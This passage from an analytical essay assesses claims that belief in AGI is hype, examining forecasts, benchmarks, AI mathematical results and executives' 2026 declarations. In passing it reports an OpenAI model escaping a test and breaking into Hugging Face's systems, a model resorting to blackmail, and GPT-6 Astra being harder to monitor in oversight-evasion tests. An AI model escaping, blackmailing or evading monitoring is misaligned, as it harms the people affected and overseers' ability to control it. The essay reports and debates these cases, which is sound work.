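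O'Sullivan suggests that the diversion might happen when researchers who could have worked on AI for social good join labs building ever larger language models, drawn by the money and prestige. This seems likely to happen to some extent, but neither he nor Heaven shows that practical AI projects have lost funding overall. An investor who gave up on AGI might buy property or another software company instead of funding better health care. General-purpose models can also do practical work, so it is hard to separate spending on AGI from spending on practical projects.

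A past example helps the skeptics more, because it shows that big promises and a foreign rival can lead a government to waste money on AI. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into its Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for broad advances in AI and worried about Japanese competition. The AI Now Institute says that everyone now regards the program as a failure, and notes that it too relied on scaling up computing power and data.

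Heaven also says that AGI gives people an excuse to avoid hard political problems, and at least one case supports him. Tech Policy Press reports that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, dismissed concern about AI's carbon emissions on the grounds that AGI will fix the climate. This is a terrible argument if AGI is far off, and a risky one even if it is close. The emissions could be large, since the developer of the Ohio campus plans about 9.2 gigawatts of natural-gas generation to support that site alone. Schmidt's remark doesn't show, however, that governments have cut climate programs because they expect AGI.

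Tina Law's complaint about policymakers has better support. O'Sullivan notes that President Biden's executive order on AI put its strongest obligations on very large models and future systems, and that Britain built a taskforce around extreme risks. Effective altruism, a well-funded philanthropic movement, paid for AI safety research and encouraged people to take jobs in government. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the assumptions behind AI extinction risk in *AI going rogue?* and argue that speculation about such risks harms efforts to regulate the damage AI does now.

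But attention to one danger doesn't have to come at the expense of another. O'Sullivan concedes that Biden's order also dealt with civil rights, labor and discrimination, and that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its protections for large models. Belief in AGI isn't simply a distraction from regulation, since it can lead to special rules for advanced AI or to no rules at all, and it has also pushed policy in the opposite direction from the one Law fears. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing for Tech Policy Press, say that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1.

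### The argument from interests

Other critics argue that belief in AGI flourishes because powerful people find it useful, whether or not those people sincerely believe in it. This argument is stronger than one based on Heaven's puppet masters, because it doesn't require anyone to keep a secret.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls the mechanism "deep hype". Ordinary hype rises quickly and often ends in disappointment. Deep hype consists of promises about a transformed civilization in an undefined future. These are almost impossible to check now, so attention and investment can continue for much longer. A narrowly defined technology such as insulin has trouble recovering from failure because everyone knows what it was supposed to do, but AGI is vague enough that its promoters can promise new medicines, cheap goods or military dominance, depending on the audience. Venture capitalists do well from this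 kind of uncertainty, and Altman spent more than half his career as one. He also has a stake in Worldcoin, which offers identity checks for a world full of AI, and his other company helps create the need for them.

This is a good account of how a false belief could last, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. The paper draws on selected statements by AGI's promoters. It suggests that their changing dates for AGI often reflect funding cycles, but doesn't compare the dates with the funding. It also says that AGI counts as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", after acknowledging that researchers disagree about whether it is feasible.

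The AI Now Institute makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. AI companies have improved their models largely by adding data and computing power, which a few big firms already control. The belief that adding more will lead to AGI keeps money going to those firms. The institute thinks warnings of extinction have a similar effect, because they make AI seem all-powerful and encourage the idea of a race with China. Yudkowsky's warnings helped DeepMind get funding, which gives this some support. But he didn't want that outcome, so the fact that such warnings benefit the industry doesn't prove that they are meant to.

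O'Sullivan's best evidence about motives is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that people who talk of saving humanity put money first when the two conflict. They did on that occasion, although some employees may have acted because they trusted Altman more than the board.

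The argument from interests can explain almost any forecast, which is a weakness. O'Sullivan says that a wait of five to 20 years is ideal because it is near enough to justify investment and far enough to avoid accountability. Heaven's unnamed executive preferred six months to a year. If both dates are convenient, convenience doesn't tell us much about why people choose either one. Heaven complains that AGI believers can explain away any disappointment, but this theory about them is somewhat flexible in the same way.

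The essay's admirers also have commitments, though these don't make them wrong. Guillaud sees superintelligence as a portrait of unbridled capitalism, and cites the writer Ted Chiang's remark that the imagined machine grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, as every startup dreams of doing. Mind Matters' *At tech mag* endorses Heaven from a nearly opposite position. The site's publisher is committed to "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", which makes the idea of a machine equal to a person unwelcome from the start.

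### Warnings from people who left

Profit is a poor explanation for some of the loudest warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported him and estimated the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at above 10 percent. Yudkowsky has spent 25 years at a nonprofit arguing for a version of this view.

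In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball gives an answer that doesn't involve lying. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself. People inside the industry absorb the story, and some take it with them when they leave.

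In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but denies that they know anything special. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Ball says he could have made up that story himself, and that Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air".

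Ball has a point about the number, because a probability of extinction isn't worth much without the reasoning behind it, whoever supplies it. But this is a demand for better arguments, and it leaves nothing in Coxon's case for the profit motive to explain. Coxon's case also fits poorly with Heaven's complaint about hidden truths, since Coxon pointed to a public event that anyone could look up.

Ball then cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the model escaped because OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left it a route to the internet. On that account, the AI wasn't out of control, and its operators could have switched it off if they had been paying attention. This is a fair objection to headlines about a machine going rogue, but it does very little to rebut Coxon, who had said the companies weren't acting responsibly.

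## What forecasts and AI progress since the essay show

Heaven's most checkable charge is that believers in AGI keep believing whatever the evidence. He writes that they predict its arrival with "the precision of numerologists", then shrug and choose another date when the first one passes. His example is the disappointing release of GPT-5 in August 2025. He says believers responded by moving their dates back rather than concluding that AGI was unattainable, or at least unattainable with a language model. He doesn't name anyone who did this or say how far their dates moved.

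The comparison with People Unlimited, an Arizona group whose members believe they are immortal, makes Heaven's charge sound worse. "The general consensus was that every death was a suicide," Cohen told MIT Technology Review, so no death could count against the belief. If AGI believers treat missed forecast dates the same way, Heaven is right about them.

### When postponing is reasonable

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in each of the next five years and a 50 percent chance of arriving later. If year one passes without AGI, the forecaster has to drop that year's 10 percent and rescale the other 90 to total 100. The chance that AGI arrives in years two to five becomes 40/90, or about 44 percent. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, moves from the end of year five to a later date.

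How far the median moves depends on the probabilities given to later years. If the forecaster spread the second 50 percent evenly over the following ten years, the median moves to the end of year six. If year two also passes without AGI, it moves to the end of year seven. The median stays exactly five years away for the first five years, which looks terrible from the outside, although the forecaster has only taken into account that AGI hasn't arrived. Meanwhile, the chance of AGI arriving within the original five years falls from 50 percent to 44, 37.5, 29 and then 17 as each of the first four years passes without it.

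Someone who was certain that AGI would arrive in year one, and is now certain of year two, does resemble People Unlimited. The first belief left no probability for any other year, so rescaling it can't produce the second. This person should have lost faith in whatever method produced the first date.

GPT-5 also gave forecasters evidence beyond the passing of time. A disappointing model is a good reason to expect slower progress, but it is only weak evidence that AGI is impossible, much as one failed drug trial doesn't show that a disease is incurable. So believers who moved their AGI dates later after GPT-5 responded roughly as they should have.

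It is easier to hold people to published forecasts than to predictions that others remember them making. In the Hacker News discussion that frontpage preserves, one reader remembered people expecting AGI from GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, then GPT-4o, and compared them to doomsday prophets who always have another date. Someone else replied that hardly anybody had said this. A third reader quoted Altman's claim that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", which is bold but doesn't include a date.

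### How published timelines have moved

The most famous recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several coauthors published in April 2025. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of coauthor Scott Alexander, pointed out that the most likely single year in such forecasts comes before the median, because possible roadblocks stretch out the later dates. That makes the 2027 in the title less of a deadline than it looks. In December 2025 the authors released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their old one, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the meantime.

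The "biological anchors" forecast moved the other way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power a transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. The median estimate was about 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 in 2022.

Alexander later reviewed the forecast and concluded that most of its error came from its estimate of the speed of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly researchers learn to get the same performance from less computing power. Cotra had taken the estimate from the only study available at the time, and it was much too low. It is a bit early to call the 2050 date itself wrong, but people can find and correct this sort of mistake in a forecast, which they can't do with a prophecy.

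One unconvinced reader of the review suspected that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that if the figure for algorithmic progress had been better, other figures would have shifted to keep the date respectable. Cotra had said that the 2022 changes came largely from thinking and talking to people, not from events in the world. Alexander replied that looking into it had made him believe the social pressure explanation less. If the reader was right, though, the pressure made AGI look further away, which is the opposite of the bias Heaven describes.

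Two people who follow AI closely gave very different forecasts in November 2026. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In an essay published on 13 November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel instead expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

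Published timelines have therefore moved both earlier and later, for reasons the forecasters can state. But these forecasters are careful and write their forecasts down. Heaven may have been thinking of the enthusiasts who post on social media, and his charge could be fair when applied to them.

Heaven also says that forecasters have "no real stakes in the game", but some do. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many believers in short timelines gather, one user offered to bet them up to $10,000 that they were wrong and mentioned a bet already under way.

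### A similar charge against the doomers

That offer appeared under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay in which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could disprove. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they are hardly AGI skeptics. They open the essay by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

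Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares make predictions about future superintelligence but none that anyone can test on earlier systems. When today's models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behavior is little evidence of a model's real motives, since companies trained it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but you'd eat the cookies unless you had specific evidence of a plot.

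They then go through the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer for "alien drives", such as a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They think this behavior looks human, because people blackmail each other and Hitler was a real person. This is a decent argument, but it fits poorly with their title's claim that the theory is unfalsifiable. If the evidence favors human drives over alien ones, then evidence can count against the theory, which makes it doubtful but falsifiable. The better criticism is that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models and tend to explain new findings only after they appear.

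One forum commenter argued that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so their absence today proves little. That may be true, but it leaves the rest of us with very little to check before it is too late, which makes the doomers' position uncomfortable even if they are right. Another commenter thought the word "alien" was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

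Barnett and colleagues' own optimism is easier to test. They say that AI companies have made language models much more controllable by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing what they find. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. The optimists can't count on each model being easier to control than the last, though one bad result doesn't refute them.

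None of this tells us when AGI will arrive. The Mechanize founders and the doomers mostly disagree about whether it will kill everyone.

### The evidence since October 2025

Vallor saw no real evidence that AGI is near or inevitable. Nobody has shown that it is inevitable, but there is now a lot of evidence that AI is gaining abilities quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, which would be poor performance for an employee. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR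 has changed its tasks since 2025 and made them harder. The tasks are largely software work, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers.

AI's results in mathematics are more striking. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July an AI model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao said that anyone could verify the counterexample very quickly, but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November, again with AI.

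These results weaken the popular skeptical view that AI does well only on problems people have already solved. Nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis, so there was no answer for a model to copy. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten expressed this kind of skepticism, saying that AI coding assistants are fantastic at problems that thousands of people have already solved in public, such as writing a Game Boy emulator, and hopeless with a company's ancient private code. The commenter may well be right about private code.

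They also make it harder to agree with Heaven that nobody can "ratchet up" intelligence. The Hacker News reader said researchers routinely do so with data and computing power. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra chips, because OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising the training.

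Heaven could still be right that intelligence isn't a single quantity. A system might improve at a hundred things and stay bad at ten others, and a proof in number theory is almost no evidence of whether the same system could manage a school. Mathematics and software are unusual because a computer can often check the answer. METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is some evidence of broader progress, but not of a machine that can do whatever a person can.

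People disagree about how long the progress will last. The same blog's comments include a rough argument that if AI is equally likely to fall behind its current trend, stay on it or beat it, there is about a two-thirds chance of AGI within five to ten years. A skeptical reader replied that this assumes there won't be another "AI winter", a period when progress and funding dry up. The two-thirds figure also depends on the assumption that staying on the trend leads to AGI, which is much of what people are arguing about.

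Heaven returned to the subject in the same magazine in December 2025, in *The great AI hype correction of 2025*. He wrote that it had become obvious that large language models are not the doorway to AGI, and cited Sutskever's view that they generalize much worse than people do. Heaven's claim about these models is narrower and easier to defend than the essay's description of AGI as a dream "unmoored from reality". He made it before the mathematical results of 2026.

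### Trying to measure AGI

Heaven asked which humans a machine has to match, and at which tasks. Researchers have given different answers. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, sorted the existing definitions and proposed its own scale. The scale runs from "emerging", roughly equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A competent AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper put ChatGPT at the lowest level, so on its scale a weak form of AGI already existed in 2023.

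*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many coauthors published in October 2025, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that into ten equally weighted abilities and gives each model a percentage score, with 100 percent meaning AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent. GPT-5, whose disappointing release Heaven presents as a test of believers' faith, scored 57 percent. By this measure GPT-5 was far from AGI but a big advance on GPT-4, so a believer could stay fairly optimistic without ignoring the evidence.

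A high total score can hide serious weaknesses. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, describes a stricter proposal that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. It also has ten categories, but a system has to match the median person in every one. The researchers found that current models beat most people at tasks such as mathematics but trail far behind ordinary people at learning from experience, keeping long-term memories and understanding social situations. A model with no long-term memory could therefore score high on Hendrycks's test and still fail DeepMind's.

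Individual tests quickly stop being hard for AI systems. In March 2026 the researcher François Chollet and his collaborators launched ARC-AGI-3, in which AI agents must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments for themselves. Kahn described the abilities this requires as at the frontier of AI research. Less than six months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that Astra had saturated the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

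Skeptics can also change what they count as AGI. An Astral Codex Ten commenter argued that 10 or 20 years ago, people would have said a program that writes poetry, writes code and explains pictures was obviously AGI. In the commenter's view, people quietly changed the term to mean something more exciting once such programs existed. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, instead made a prediction that could fail. He told Information Age he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

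### Announcements that AGI has arrived

The executives who declared AGI in 2026 mostly ignored these definitions. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang then added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. This is a strange test, because a company worth $1 billion only briefly would count. Huang also gave 100,000 AI agents a zero percent chance of building Nvidia.

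Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then explained that he meant this as a spiritual statement, not a literal one. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that he didn't think anyone was close and that "it's not about Sam or me declaring it", according to Gizmodo. On a podcast, Altman suggested agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far, Windows Central reported.

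This last idea, that AGI came and hardly anybody noticed, is closer to People Unlimited than anything in Heaven's essay, because it lets the prediction count as correct whatever the world looks like. A forecaster who postpones AGI, by contrast, admits that it hasn't arrived.

Brockman made the next announcement on 3 September, at the launch of Astra. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Declaring AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so it had little downside for the company. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

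Three days later Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) also reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang had told investors in August that the milestone was senseless, and his new announcement came with a reminder of how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

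Heaven's complaint about vagueness looks stronger now than it did in 2025. The same few people have called AGI an achievement, a spiritual idea and an irrelevance, sometimes within weeks. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. But the announcements don't fit the theory of the essay's unnamed executive, who saw little point in saying that AGI was already here. And although people with something to sell use the term loosely, that doesn't make the measurements by METR or Hendrycks less precise.

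Some of the confusion comes from the audience. In July Altman claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In November a video spread that seemed to show him declaring that AGI had arrived too. *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, explains that the clip left out the context. An interviewer had asked whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and Altman replied that this, like AGI, has no clear line that a company suddenly crosses. He said OpenAI does use its AI to speed up work on the next models, but he answered "absolutely not" when asked about AI designing its successors without human supervision, which is roughly what people used to mean by the road to the singularity.
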